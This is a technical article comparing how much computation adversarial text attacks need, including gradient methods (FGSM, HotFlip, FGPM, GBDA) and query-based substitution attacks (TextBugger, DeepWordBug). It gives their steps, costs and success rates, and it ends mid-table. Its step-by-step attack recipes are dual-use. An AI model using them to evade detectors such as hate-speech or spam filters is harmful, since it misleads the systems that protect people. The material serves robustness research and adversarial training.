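# How fast adversarial texts can be generated: gradient, substitution and generative methods compared

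## What makes up the cost of one adversarial text

An adversarial text is an input that a language-processing model gets wrong although a human reader gets it right. The idea came from image recognition, where Christian Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that changes too small for people to notice could make a classifier fail. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, a 2019 survey by Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, credits Robin Jia and Percy Liang with the first such attack on neural networks that process text. Researchers make adversarial texts to find a model's weak points and to train the model against them. Both uses can require thousands of texts, so the time each one takes matters. Xu, Zhong and colleagues timed three methods for *Elephant in the Room* (2020) and found that, on long reviews, the slowest took over twenty times as long per text as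 the fastest.

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gives an example from a film review. A sentiment classifier (a program that sorts reviews into positive and negative) labelled the sentence "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" positive, but the label changed to negative when two letters were swapped to make "beuatiful". A model that works with whole words has a fixed vocabulary and replaces anything outside it with the same "unknown" marker, so the typo in effect deletes the most telling word in the review. Pruthi and colleagues found that models that break words into pieces or single characters cope worse, even though they keep more of the damaged word. Each misspelling gives such a model a different input, so an attacker has more variants to choose from. One well-chosen character edit per sentence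 cut the accuracy of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, from 90.3% to 45.8%.

The computation goes into choosing the edit. Pruthi and colleagues tried the permitted swaps, deletions, insertions and keyboard slips until one changed the label, and they had to run the classifier again for every trial. Random typos need no such search, but they do much less damage to current models. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) corrupted text with 20% character typos, and the share of decisions that flipped fell from 16.0% for a model with 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 6.0% for one with 9 billion. Size is not the only factor. Among the 28 more accurate models in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), typos lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 26 percentage points, and the model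 with the best score on clean text was among the fragile ones. The effect also depends on the task. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), light typos barely affected the Qwen models at judging whether one sentence follows from another, while heavy typos lowered their score on mathematics problems from about 40 to about 27. None of these three studies searched for the most damaging typos, so the models are at least as vulnerable as the results show and may be more so.

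### What an attacker can see

The victim model is the model the attacker wants to mislead. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute anything from them. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit texts and see the output, which may be a score for each class or only a label. A query is one request for the victim's output on a candidate text.

The model converts each word or word piece (a token) into an embedding, a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers. It then computes its output from these vectors in a forward pass. A backward pass runs through the same layers in reverse and yields gradients, which show how the output would change if each number changed slightly. Every query makes the victim model run a forward pass. An attacker needs white-box access to run a backward pass on it.

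Zhang and colleagues state the attacker's goal formally. If *f* is the victim classifier and *y* the correct class of a text *x*, so that *f*(*x*) = *y*, the attacker wants a changed text *x′* with *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*. But *y* must still be the correct class of *x′*. Limiting the size of the change largely guarantees this for images, but not for text. Xu and colleagues point out that without a separate condition the task would be trivial, because an attacker could replace "amazing" with "awful" and the classifier would correctly change its prediction. They therefore ask human judges whether the altered text still has its original label. A method's validity is the share of its generated texts that humans still assign to the intended class.

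### Why words are harder than pixels

An image consists of numbers that can take almost any value, so an attacker can compute a gradient, nudge every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the model's error, and still have an image. The same nudge applied to a word's embedding almost certainly produces a vector that matches no word, because words are isolated points in a space of, say, 300 dimensions. Rounding to the nearest word may simply return the original, leaving the text unchanged. It may also return a word so far from the original that the effect predicted from the gradient may not occur.

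The problem disappears when the result doesn't need to be readable text. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) add perturbations directly to embeddings while training a model and leave them as vectors. An outside attacker can't do this, because a deployed model accepts only text.

Because text is discrete, an attack can waste computation on token sequences that no typed string would produce. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox from the Technical University of Munich for testing large language models, includes a filter for these sequences. Over 3,000 runs of one gradient-guided attack, the filter rejected 56.4% of the candidates before they were tested for success.

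Zhang and colleagues list two difficulties with attacking text besides its discreteness. First, people notice a changed word far more readily than a changed pixel, and a spelling checker may undo the edit before the model receives it. Second, a small edit can reverse the meaning, such as deleting a "not".

### Three families of methods

Gradient methods use white-box access to calculate which changes to the embeddings would most degrade the victim model's performance. They must then find real words whose embeddings are close to the changed ones.

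Substitution methods edit the text character by character or word by word, checking the victim model's output as they go. They can work with black-box access, and they take longer the more edits they try.

Generative methods first train a separate model to write adversarial texts. After training, it can produce new texts without running the victim model.

The categories of methods overlap. HotFlip, a 2018 method, uses gradients to propose token replacements. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes it as gradient-guided, whereas Xu and colleagues group it with methods that search for the best edit. When comparing how much computation methods need, the category matters less than the number of forward and backward passes and the amount of work required before the first text appears.

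### From attempts to usable texts

Two formulas cover all three families:

*total cost = one-time training cost + number of attempts × cost per attempt*

*cost per usable text = cost per attempt ÷ (success rate × validity)*

The success rate is the share of attempts after which the victim gives the wrong output. The second formula leaves out training. For a gradient or substitution attack on an existing classifier, the training cost is usually zero or close to it. For a generator, training may be most of the total cost, but its cost per text, called the amortised cost, falls as the number of texts grows. An attacker who wants *U* usable texts needs about *U* ÷ (success rate × validity) attempts, and that number goes into the first formula.

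Suppose 100 attempts take two seconds each, 50 of them mislead the victim, and human readers still assign 40 of those 50 to the intended class. The success rate is 0.5, the validity is 0.8, and each usable text takes 2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8) = 5 seconds. This calculation is correct only because the readers judged just the successful texts. If they had judged all 100, and the 50 failures had all kept their meaning, validity would have been 0.9, and the formula would have given 45 usable texts instead of the actual 40.

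That error is likely in practice, because edits that change a classifier's answer change the meaning more often than other edits do. Xu and colleagues concluded that the methods they tested with human judges partly "cheat" by reversing the sentiment of the original sentence.

A low success rate can outweigh any reduction in the work per attempt. *PivotAttack* (2026) compares substitution methods under a limit of 100 queries per text, and its own method succeeds against BERT in 9.7% of cases. If every attempt used all 100 queries, one success would take about 1,030 queries, not counting any check on validity.

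### Seconds, queries and FLOPs

The formulas work in any unit, and researchers use three. One is wall-clock time, the number of seconds that pass. It is hard to compare across studies because it depends on everything that affects speed, including the hardware. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier study of attacks on hate-speech detectors and ran one of the detectors on a slower graphics card than the original team had used. They attributed the difference in attack times to the card.

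The number of queries does not depend on hardware, and a black-box attacker has to limit it. But a query to a model with 10 billion parameters counts the same as a query to one with 100 million, although it takes a hundred times as much arithmetic for the same text.

The third unit counts that arithmetic in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. For a transformer model, a forward pass takes roughly 2*NL* FLOPs, where *N* is the number of parameters and *L* the number of tokens. A classifier with 100 million parameters therefore uses about 10 billion FLOPs on a 50-token review. A full backward pass takes about twice as many FLOPs as a forward pass, but half of them go into parameter gradients, which are needed for training and not for an attack. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) counts 2*NL* for a backward pass that stops at the input.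 One forward and one backward pass thus come to 4*NL* or 6*NL*, depending on whether the parameter gradients are counted.

*AdversariaLLM* records all three units. It deals with jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse, but the same records would suit any adversarial text. It logs the time and FLOPs for each step of an attack, and the total time for each run. It also separates the effort of finding a prompt from the effort of sampling the victim's answers to it. A single total would not distinguish attacks that put nearly all their effort into the search from those that hardly search and instead sample many answers until a harmful one turns up. Of the four other frameworks in the toolbox's comparison, three track no budget, and the fourth tracks only the wall-clock time of a whole run.

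An invented example shows how much the comparison depends on the unit of measurement. Method A finds an adversarial text with 100 queries, one after another, to a victim with 100 million parameters. Method B uses a rewriting model with 10 billion parameters, which processes a 50-token review, writes a 50-token replacement and checks it with one query. In this example, both methods succeed equally often, training adds nothing to the total, a query takes 10 milliseconds on the attacker's own machine, and the rewriting takes two seconds.

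| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the victim | 100 | 1 |
| FLOPs | 1 trillion | about 2 trillion |
| Time, victim on the attacker's machine | 1 second | about 2 seconds |
| Time, victim behind a limit of one request per second | about 100 seconds | about 3 seconds |

The methods are the same in every row. Method A uses half as many FLOPs and half as much local time as Method B, but Method B makes a hundredth as many queries and is more than thirty times faster when the victim model is rate-limited.

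Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, argue for FLOPs as the common unit. They borrow from classical computer security, which rates a system by its work factor, the computing effort needed to break it. Their first reason is that FLOPs stay the same whatever the graphics card, software or batch size, all of which can shift wall-clock time by orders of magnitude. Their second is that FLOPs can be added up across different parts of an attack, such as gradient steps, calls to a helper model and checks by a judge model. Their third is that FLOPs can be converted to energy, hours or dollars by multiplying by a factor for the hardware or the contract.

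Ehghaghi and colleagues' complaint about query budgets is fair. In their experiments, one step of the gradient-based attack runs 128 candidate texts through the victim model and adds a backward pass, while one step of an attack with ready-made templates runs a single prompt. Under a budget of ten steps, the two count as equal. Papers also define "query" differently. *AdversariaLLM* counts every forward pass as a query, so it would record at least 128 queries where Ehghaghi and colleagues count one step.

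The last of their reasons is the weakest, because multiplying by a factor preserves the ranking of two methods only if the same factor applies to both, and often it does not. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Efficiency Misnomer* that the ranking of models can change with the measure of efficiency, and that FLOPs don't account for the time a chip spends fetching data from memory or for how much work can run in parallel. *The Framework Tax* (2023) also says that FLOPs often fail to predict real running time. An attack that must wait for one answer before choosing its next edit leaves much of a graphics card idle unless the attacker works on many texts at once, whereas a generator can fill the card with a large batch from the start. Ehghaghi and colleagues list memory bandwidth, latency and parallelism among the things their measure may miss.

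When the victim runs on somebody else's server, FLOPs also leave out network delay, queueing and the price of queries. One of the commercial detectors in the study by Becker and colleagues had a limit of 60 requests a minute, so an attack that needs 100 requests takes over a minute and a half, however little arithmetic it involves. Becker and colleagues paid nothing for access to the commercial detectors, so their scarce resource was time, but with a paid service it may be money. The operator of the service, not the attacker, performs most of the FLOPs, because it runs every forward pass of the victim. If the operator keeps the number of parameters secret, an outsider can only guess at *N* but can still count the queries.

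## Gradient methods: one fast step, then a search for real words

The simplest gradient attack takes a single forward and backward pass through the victim model. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced it for images in 2014 as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

Let *x* be the embeddings of a text with *n* words, which makes *n* × *d* numbers if each embedding has *d* dimensions. Let *J*(*x*) be the loss, which is low when the classifier gives the correct class a high probability. The gradient ∇*J* gives the slope of the loss for each number. For a small shift δ,

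*J*(*x* + δ) ≈ *J*(*x*) + δ · ∇*J*

Suppose the attacker may move each number by at most ε. The last term is largest when every number moves by the full ε, upwards where its slope is positive and downwards where it is negative. This gives the FGSM formula:

*x′* = *x* + ε · sign(∇*J*)

The method involves no iteration or trial and error. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, note that it works on any differentiable model with continuous inputs, and that a larger ε makes an error more likely but also makes the change easier to notice. This completes the attack on an image, but with a text the attacker now has *n* vectors that match no words.

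### Rounding to the nearest word

In *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2018) turned the shifted vectors back into text with a nearest-neighbour search, which replaces each vector with the real word whose embedding is closest. On film reviews and newswire stories, they reported adversarial texts that differed from the originals by only a few words, sometimes by one. They withdrew the paper two days after posting it because it lacked "some crucial details", so its results are weak evidence. The method remained in use as a standard baseline. In *TextBugger*, for example, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) compared their own attack with FGSM plus nearest-neighbour search.

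A year after *Elephant in the Room*, the same team judged the recipe much more harshly. In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021) write that the recipe treats all words as equally vulnerable and replaces every one with its nearest neighbour, which produces "word-salad outputs".

The two accounts are compatible if ε differed between them. With a small ε, most shifted vectors are still closest to the words they came from, so only a few words change. If those changes don't alter the label, the attacker has to raise ε, which changes words throughout the text. Many of these words, such as "the" or "of", contribute little to the classifier's decision, so replacing them damages the sentence and barely helps the attack.

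Some geometry shows why the rounding step loses so much. Let *s* be the shift that FGSM gives to one word, *v* the vector from that word to a possible replacement, and θ the angle between them. The replacement lies closer to the shifted point than the original word does only if

|*v*| < 2 |*s*| cos θ

Almost any two directions in 300 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If 50,000 candidate words lay in random directions, the one best aligned with the FGSM shift would have a cosine of only about 0.25. The shift would then have to be at least twice as long as the distance to that word before rounding selected it, so the swap would move the embedding at most an eighth of the shift's length in the intended direction. Real embeddings cluster by meaning, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

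Other researchers found that the method often fails. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization* (2018) describes attacks through the embedding layer as efficient but with a "poor success rate". Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, found that ordinary embedding perturbations rarely turned back into effective adversarial texts. They did better by building each perturbation from directions that lead to real words and swapping only the word with the largest perturbation. In one example, changing "this" to "that" turned a negative prediction positive.

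### What the search costs

Take a text of 200 words, a vocabulary of 50,000 words and embeddings of 300 dimensions. A brute-force search compares every shifted vector with every word in the vocabulary. Since |*x′* − *w*|² = |*x′*|² − 2*x′* · *w* + |*w*|², and the squared length of each word vector *w* needs computing only once for all texts, each comparison comes down to one product of two vectors, or 300 multiplications. The total is

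200 × 50,000 × 300 = 3 billion multiplications.

If the victim is a small convolutional classifier (CNN), it slides filters along the text, each covering a few neighbouring words at a time. With 100 filters each of widths 3, 4 and 5, it needs 100 × (3 + 4 + 5) × 300 = 360,000 multiplications at each position, or about 72 million for the whole text. The backward pass to the embeddings adds at most about another 72 million. Computing the gradient therefore takes under 5% of the method's arithmetic, and the search takes the rest.

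This example illustrates the arithmetic, but the running time can be quite different. The search is one large matrix multiplication, which suits a graphics processor. Counting additions too, it takes 6 billion FLOPs, which a card that sustains 10 trillion FLOPs per second can finish in less than a millisecond. An index can also sort the embeddings in advance so that the program compares each vector with only a small part of the vocabulary, though it may sometimes miss the closest word.

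The size of the victim model matters even more. By the 2*NL* rule, a transformer with 100 million parameters needs about 40 billion FLOPs for a forward pass over 200 tokens, and as many again for a backward pass that stops at the input. The search would then be a small part of the total computation. It accounts for most of the computation only with small classifiers like those that researchers usually attacked in 2018.

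A trained decoder can replace the search. In *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (2024), an encoder turns the text into a vector, FGSM shifts that vector once, and a decoder generates text from the result. The researchers trained the encoder and decoder together with a classifier, so this variant requires one-time training that the nearest-neighbour version does not.

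### Changing one word at a time

Most later gradient attacks avoid the word salad by editing one word at a time, checking the victim's output after each edit and stopping as soon as the label changes. Papernot and colleagues already did this in 2016. Their victim was an LSTM (a recurrent network that reads a text word by word and carries a memory forward) that they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They computed the derivative of the current class's score with respect to each embedding coordinate. Then they picked a word in the review and searched a 10,000-word dictionary for the replacement whose embedding difference from that word best matched the signs of those derivatives. If the label didn't change, they moved on to another word.

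Papernot and colleagues reached a 100% error rate on the model's 2,000 training reviews by changing an average of 9.18 words per review, out of about 71. The resulting texts were often poor. In one, "I wouldn't rent this one" became "Excellent wouldn't rent this one". The survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019) states that choosing words at random makes grammatical errors very likely. Matching signs also discards information, because a coordinate with almost no influence on the output counts as much as one with a large influence.

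DeepFool, another attack from image recognition, repeats the gradient step. It treats the boundary between two classes as flat and moves to the nearest point on it. If *f* is a score that is positive for one class and negative for the other, that step is −*f*(*x*) ∇*f* / |∇*f*|². Real boundaries curve, so the program recomputes the gradient at the new point and moves again until the class changes. Every round requires another forward and backward pass.

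For images, this yields very small perturbations. For text, the final point lies so barely across the boundary that rounding to a real word can easily move it back, so the attacker has to overshoot on purpose. In their 2021 experiments, Xu and colleagues also noticed that both FGSM and DeepFool tended to succeed more in one direction, for example by turning positive reviews negative much more readily than the reverse.

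### HotFlip's shortcut

The gradient can do more than give a direction in which to move. It can also score every real replacement directly, and then no vector ever needs rounding. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, a paper that reached its conference in 2018, used this idea mainly on a classifier that reads individual characters. If *g* is the gradient at one position, *e*(*a*) the embedding of the current character and *e*(*b*) that of a candidate, the estimated rise in the loss is

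score(*a* → *b*) = (*e*(*b*) − *e*(*a*)) · *g*

This is the approximation FGSM uses, except that the shift must end on a real character. One forward and one backward pass give *g* at every position, and vector products, which take little compute, then rank all possible swaps. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes the alternative of running a forward pass for every possible swap.

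To make several edits in a row, Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam search, which keeps the best few partly edited texts at each step. With a beam width of *b* and a budget of *r* edits, the search takes on the order of *br* forward passes and as many backward passes. Testing every swap exactly would take *brL*|*V*| forward passes, where *L* is the text's length in characters and |*V*| is the alphabet size. For a 200-character text, a 70-character alphabet, a beam width of 10 and a budget of 20 edits, that means about 200 passes in each direction instead of 2.8 million forward passes.

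In tests on short news items, Ebrahimi and colleagues' character-level attack misled the classifier in over 90% of cases, even when success required the classifier to be at least 90% confident in the wrong answer. At a confidence threshold of 50%, the search changed only 4.18% of the characters on average. The changes had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.49% on the clean texts to 85.71% on the altered ones.

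To preserve meaning when swapping words, Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and they ruled out changes to common function words. Under these rules they found only 41 adversarial texts with one or two changed words, 2% of the film-review sentences the classifier had labelled correctly. Scoring took as little computation as before, but almost no permitted swap changed the label. At a 2% success rate, each success takes fifty attempts on average.

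Speed also depends on how often the attacker recomputes the gradient. Ebrahimi and colleagues needed a new batch of altered texts at every training step, so they applied all the top-scoring swaps after a single backward pass. This removes the beam search, but the estimates don't account for how the swaps affect one another, and the attack is weaker. *White-to-Black* (2019) lists two drawbacks of the full method: the computation it needs depends on the search, and it uses nothing from one text to speed up the next.

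### FGPM: scoring synonyms with one gradient

The Fast Gradient Projection Method (FGPM) applies the same kind of score to a short list of synonyms. In *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) wanted an attack fast enough to run while training a more robust classifier.

Before the attack starts, the program fixes a synonym set for each word in the original text. The set contains every word within a distance of 0.5 in an embedding space. Ordinary embeddings often place opposites such as "cheap" and "expensive" close together because they occur in similar contexts, so Wang and colleagues used counter-fitted embeddings, which other researchers had adjusted with the help of dictionaries to move antonyms apart. If the program changes the same position twice, the second replacement must still be a synonym of the original word, which prevents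 the meaning from drifting further with each swap.

Each iteration then has four steps:

1. Run a forward and a backward pass to get the gradient of the loss at every word.
2. For each word *w*, compute (*ŵ* − *w*) · ∇*J* for every synonym *ŵ*, and keep the synonym with the highest value.
3. Compare these winners across the text and make the single swap with the highest value.
4. Stop if the classifier now gives a wrong answer and less than a quarter of the words have changed. Otherwise, start again with the new text.

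The product in step 2 equals the length of the gradient multiplied by how far the synonym lies from the original word along the gradient's direction, which is the "projection" in the name. Even a distant synonym scores low if the change from the original word is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, or if the gradient at that position is close to zero.

For a news item of 40 words with five synonyms each, an attack that tests every synonym exactly needs 200 queries before its first swap. FGPM needs one forward pass, one backward pass and 200 dot products of 300-dimensional vectors, or 60,000 multiplications. It doesn't need to search the whole vocabulary during the attack, because that search was done once, when the synonym sets were built.

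Wang and colleagues timed five attacks on 200 texts from AG's News, a collection of short news items in four categories. Three of the four competing attacks query the classifier without using gradients. PWWS ranks words by their influence and by how much the best synonym lowers the classifier's confidence. GSA greedily picks the synonym that lowers that confidence most. IGA searches for combinations of synonyms with a genetic algorithm. The fourth competitor is a variant of Papernot and colleagues' method, restricted to synonyms.

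| Attack | Time on CNN (s) | Time on LSTM (s) | LSTM time ÷ CNN time | Accuracy left, CNN | Accuracy left, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | – | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| FGPM | 8 | 29 | 3.6 | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Papernot variant | 74 | 1,676 | 23 | 72.0% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 122 | 28,203 | 231 | 37.5% | 30.0% |
| GSA | 276 | 643 | 2.3 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| IGA | 965 | 47,142 | 49 | 30.0% | 26.5% |

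On the CNN, FGPM took 0.04 seconds per text and did as much damage as PWWS in a fifteenth of the time. IGA did somewhat more damage than FGPM but took 120 times as long. The Papernot variant shows that using a gradient doesn't by itself make an attack fast. Wang and colleagues explain that its iterations are quick but it needs many more of them because its swaps are less effective.

The differences in speed are larger when failed attempts are included. FGPM reduced the CNN's correct answers on the 200 texts by 100, while the Papernot variant reduced them by only 31. Assuming the times cover all 200 attempts, the average time per success was 0.08 seconds with FGPM, 1.2 seconds with PWWS, 2.4 seconds with the Papernot variant and 8.4 seconds with IGA.

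### Why the LSTM changes the picture

FGPM was over 970 times as fast as PWWS on the LSTM, compared with 15 times on the CNN. This is partly because a CNN can process all positions of a text at the same time, while an LSTM must process them in order. A 40-word text takes an LSTM 40 sequential steps, and a backward pass goes through them in reverse. Wang and colleagues also stacked three LSTM layers. Each query therefore takes longer, and the extra time adds up for an attack that makes hundreds of queries.

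That explanation can't account for the whole gap. If a query to the LSTM takes *k* times as long as one to the CNN, an attack that makes the same queries to both should take about *k* times as long on the LSTM. GSA relies on queries throughout, and it took only 2.3 times as long. PWWS took 231 times as long, going from over twice as fast as GSA on the CNN to 44 times slower on the LSTM. PWWS might need more swaps against the LSTM, but hardly a hundred times more, since the texts and their synonyms are the same.

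The same pattern appears on the two other datasets that Wang and colleagues used. PWWS took about 170 and 150 times as long on the LSTM as on the CNN, while GSA took less than twice as long. The most likely cause seems to be how the programs were run. For example, one program may have sent candidate texts to the CNN in large batches but to the LSTM one at a time, or the tests may have run on different machines. This is a guess, because Wang and colleagues don't name their hardware or discuss the jump.

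The comparison with GSA is therefore safer. Across the three datasets and three types of classifier, FGPM was between about 12 and 77 times as fast as GSA, and it reduced classifier accuracy further in every case. Wang and colleagues' summary that FGPM is about 20 times faster than the next fastest attack refers to this comparison. The four-digit speedups over IGA and PWWS on recurrent models reflect the implementations at least as much as the methods. The tests also leave out HotFlip, which uses nearly the same score as FGPM, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from the synonym sets.

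Synonym sets based on distance don't guarantee good English either. In Wang and colleagues' examples, "a high school student" becomes "a high school schoolchildren" and "the apparel industry" becomes "the clothe industry". A reader would probably still choose the right topic, but Wang and colleagues report no human evaluation, so we don't know how long FGPM takes to produce a usable text.

### Optimising once, then sampling

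FGPM produces one altered text per run, tailored to one victim model. These texts are less effective against other models. Those made against the CNN reduced the LSTM's accuracy to 72.5%, while those made against the LSTM itself reduced it to 31.0%. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) presents a slower method, the gradient-based distributional attack (GBDA), which produces many variants of the same text.

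The attacker optimises a table of probabilities instead of searching for one altered text. For a text of *n* tokens and a vocabulary of *V* tokens, the table has *n* × *V* entries, each giving the probability of one token at one position. At the start, nearly all the probability is on the original tokens. The victim can process the table directly, using the probability-weighted average of the token embeddings at each position. Because the probabilities vary smoothly, the attacker can improve them with gradient steps.

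Real texts contain whole tokens, so a mixture that misleads the victim may fail once the attacker has to choose a single token for each position. Guo and colleagues therefore used the Gumbel-softmax, a formula that adds random noise to the table and sharpens the result, so that each sample is close to a definite choice of tokens but still has a gradient. The quantity they minimised has three parts. The first falls as a wrong class overtakes the correct one, until its lead reaches a set margin. The second is a language model's measure of how unnatural the text is. The third penalises text that is less similar to the original. When they left out the second part, the attack filled the texts with nonsense words.

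All this takes far more computation than FGSM. Guo and colleagues ran 100 iterations with 10 samples each, or 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes through the victim for a single text, plus the passes through the helper models. For a 200-token text and a victim with 100 million parameters, the victim's share is about 80 trillion FLOPs. The amount of computation also grows with vocabulary size again. Averaging 768-dimensional embeddings over a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens takes 200 × 30,000 × 768, or 4.6 billion, multiplications per sample, more than the entire brute-force search in the earlier example. Guo and colleagues reported 20 seconds per text, about the same as BERT-Attack, a substitution method that needs no gradients.

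The attack cut BERT's accuracy on AG's News from 95.1% to 2.5%. Once the table is ready, drawing another variant takes almost no time, and checking it takes one forward pass. If an attacker draws 100 successful variants from one table, the 20 seconds of optimisation average 0.2 seconds per variant. But these are all versions of one original, so an attacker who needs variants of 100 different news stories must run the 20-second optimisation 100 times.

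Variants are most useful against a model whose parameters the attacker can't see. Guo and colleagues optimised the tables on GPT-2, an openly available language model that they had trained for the same task, and tried up to 1,000 samples per text on BERT. On AG's News, this reduced BERT's accuracy to 8.8% after an average of 107 queries. BERT-Attack, which queried BERT directly and needed its class scores, reduced it to 10.6% after 213. On film reviews, the GPT-2 samples took 116 queries and BERT-Attack took 454. BERT-Attack needed fewer queries on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, but it preserved less of the original meaning. Guo and colleagues then reused the GPT-2 tables against three further models, with similar results.

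The similarity term does not always preserve the meaning. One of the successful attacks that Guo and colleagues print changes "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value" in a sentence about pesticide limits, and the classifier's answer changes from "contradiction" to "entailment". Because the edit removed the negation, the new answer is arguably correct, which would mean the text is not adversarial.

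The 20 seconds also exclude tuning. The attacker has to choose weights for the three parts of the objective, and good weights for one task may not suit another. *SPARTA* (2025) adapted GBDA as a baseline for attacking models that take a written description of an object and outline that object in an image. The search for good settings took about 31 hours on 24 A100 graphics cards, or 744 card-hours. At 20 seconds per text, one card could have attacked about 134,000 texts in 744 hours.

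## Character edits and word substitutions: a cost counted in queries

The attack that takes the least computation makes random typos without running any model, but the edited texts rarely mislead a classifier. As a baseline for *TextBugger*, Li and colleagues edited a random 10% of the words in each text. These edits fooled a small CNN on 1.5% of short film reviews and 1.3% of long ones.

To do better, an attacker has to choose which words to edit and how to edit them, and queries account for most of the effort of choosing.

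### TextBugger step by step

TextBugger, the attack that Li and colleagues compared with this baseline, combines misspellings with word replacements. In the white-box version, the attacker does the following:

1. Run one forward and one backward pass, and rank the words by how strongly the victim's confidence in the correct class depends on them.
2. Make five candidate edits to the top-ranked word: insert a space, delete a letter, swap two neighbouring letters, replace a letter with a lookalike (such as "0" for "o") or a nearby key, and replace the whole word with one whose embedding is close.
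3. Query the victim with each candidate and keep the one that lowers its confidence most.
4. Compare the new text with the original using a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns a sentence into a vector. Give up if the similarity is 0.8 or lower.
5. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, go on to the next word.

A black-box attacker has no access to gradients, so it ranks words by how far the victim model's confidence falls when each one is deleted. This takes one query per word.

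The short reviews average 32 words, and the white-box attack on the CNN changed 9.8% of them, or about three words per review. That gives these totals:

| | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 1 forward pass | 1 forward pass |
| Ranking 32 words | 1 backward pass | 32 forward passes |
| Testing 5 edits on each of 3 words | 15 forward passes | 15 forward passes |
| Total | 17 passes | 48 passes |

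The two kinds of pass need about the same amount of arithmetic here, so using the gradient saves almost two thirds of the computation. The 15 is a slight overestimate, because TextBugger inserts spaces only into words of up to five letters and swaps letters only in words of five or more, so most words get four candidates.

On the attacker's own machine, the time difference can be smaller. The 32 deletion queries don't depend on one another, so a graphics card can process them as one batch. Testing the edits takes at least three rounds, because the attacker must know which edit worked best on the first word before editing the second.

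Long film reviews average 216 words, so deleting each word in turn would take 216 queries. The black-box version therefore submits each sentence on its own first and starts with the one that the victim model classifies most confidently. If a review has ten sentences of similar length, ranking the sentences and then the words in the top-ranked sentence takes about 32 queries.

Blind typos compare better with TextBugger's search when queries are counted per success. They work on one short review in 67, so an attacker who checks each result with one query needs about 67 queries per success. White-box TextBugger misled the CNN on 85.1% of short reviews. If the black-box version did as well, and its failures took no more queries than its successes, it would need 48 ÷ 0.851, or about 56 queries per success. The search's main advantage is control over which text succeeds, so blind typos are of little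 use to a spammer with one message to deliver.

TextBugger's edits also preserved the meaning well. Crowd workers gave 94.9% of its adversarial texts their original label, compared with 95.5% of unaltered texts.

### Choosing the words without testing the edits

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, which skips the second group of queries. It scores every word, then misspells the highest-scoring ones with random letter changes until it reaches a fixed edit limit, without testing which misspelling works best. A 32-word review takes about 33 queries, plus one to check whether the final text fools the classifier.

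This is a sensible way to save queries against a model with a fixed vocabulary, which treats "Texm" and "Tem" as the same unknown word. Gao and colleagues found that the type of typo made little difference against a word-level LSTM. Some of TextBugger's queries are redundant against such a model, because several of the five candidates become the same unknown word.

Testing should help more when the victim can tell misspellings apart, or when the candidates include synonyms. *TextBugger* compares the two attacks against Facebook's fastText classifier. On short film reviews, DeepWordBug changed 10% of the words and succeeded 37.0% of the time, while TextBugger changed 3.9% and succeeded 65.5% of the time. TextBugger was also faster against every online service tested, even on short reviews, where a count of queries would predict that it was slower.

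Gao and colleagues proposed several ways to score a word. The simplest replaces the word with the "unknown" marker and measures the fall in confidence. Another compares the victim model's output on the text up to the word with its output once the word is included. A recurrent network computes these outputs in a single pass, but an outside attacker doesn't see them and has to submit each partial text as a separate query.

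Across eight datasets, DeepWordBug removed on average 68% of a word-level LSTM's accuracy and just under 49% of a character-level CNN's, using the best scoring function for each model. Choosing words at random removed 6.8% and 11.0%. The attacks were allowed 30 character edits, which is generous for short texts. News items in AG's News average 41 words, so an attack on the LSTM could misspell nearly three quarters of them. Random choice lowered accuracy on that dataset by only 1.2 percentage points. Misspelling 30 of 41 words would probably do more damage than that, so the random baseline may have changed fewer words than the budget allowed.

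### Why attacks can't try everything

Suppose a text has *W* words and each has *T* possible substitutes. Every position then has *T* + 1 options, including the original word, and the number of altered texts is

(*T* + 1)^*W* − 1

If each word in a 32-word text can be kept or replaced with one of five substitutes, there are 6³² − 1, or about 8 × 10²⁴, possible texts besides the original. Trying them all at a million queries per second would take about 250 billion years. Even an attacker who knew that exactly three swaps were enough would face 620,000 combinations.

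Practical attacks search a small part of this space. The example column below uses the same 32-word text. The first three methods stop after three swaps, beam search keeps the eight best texts, and the last two methods run *g* = 20 rounds with *p* = 60 texts at a time.

| Search | What it does | Queries grow with | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
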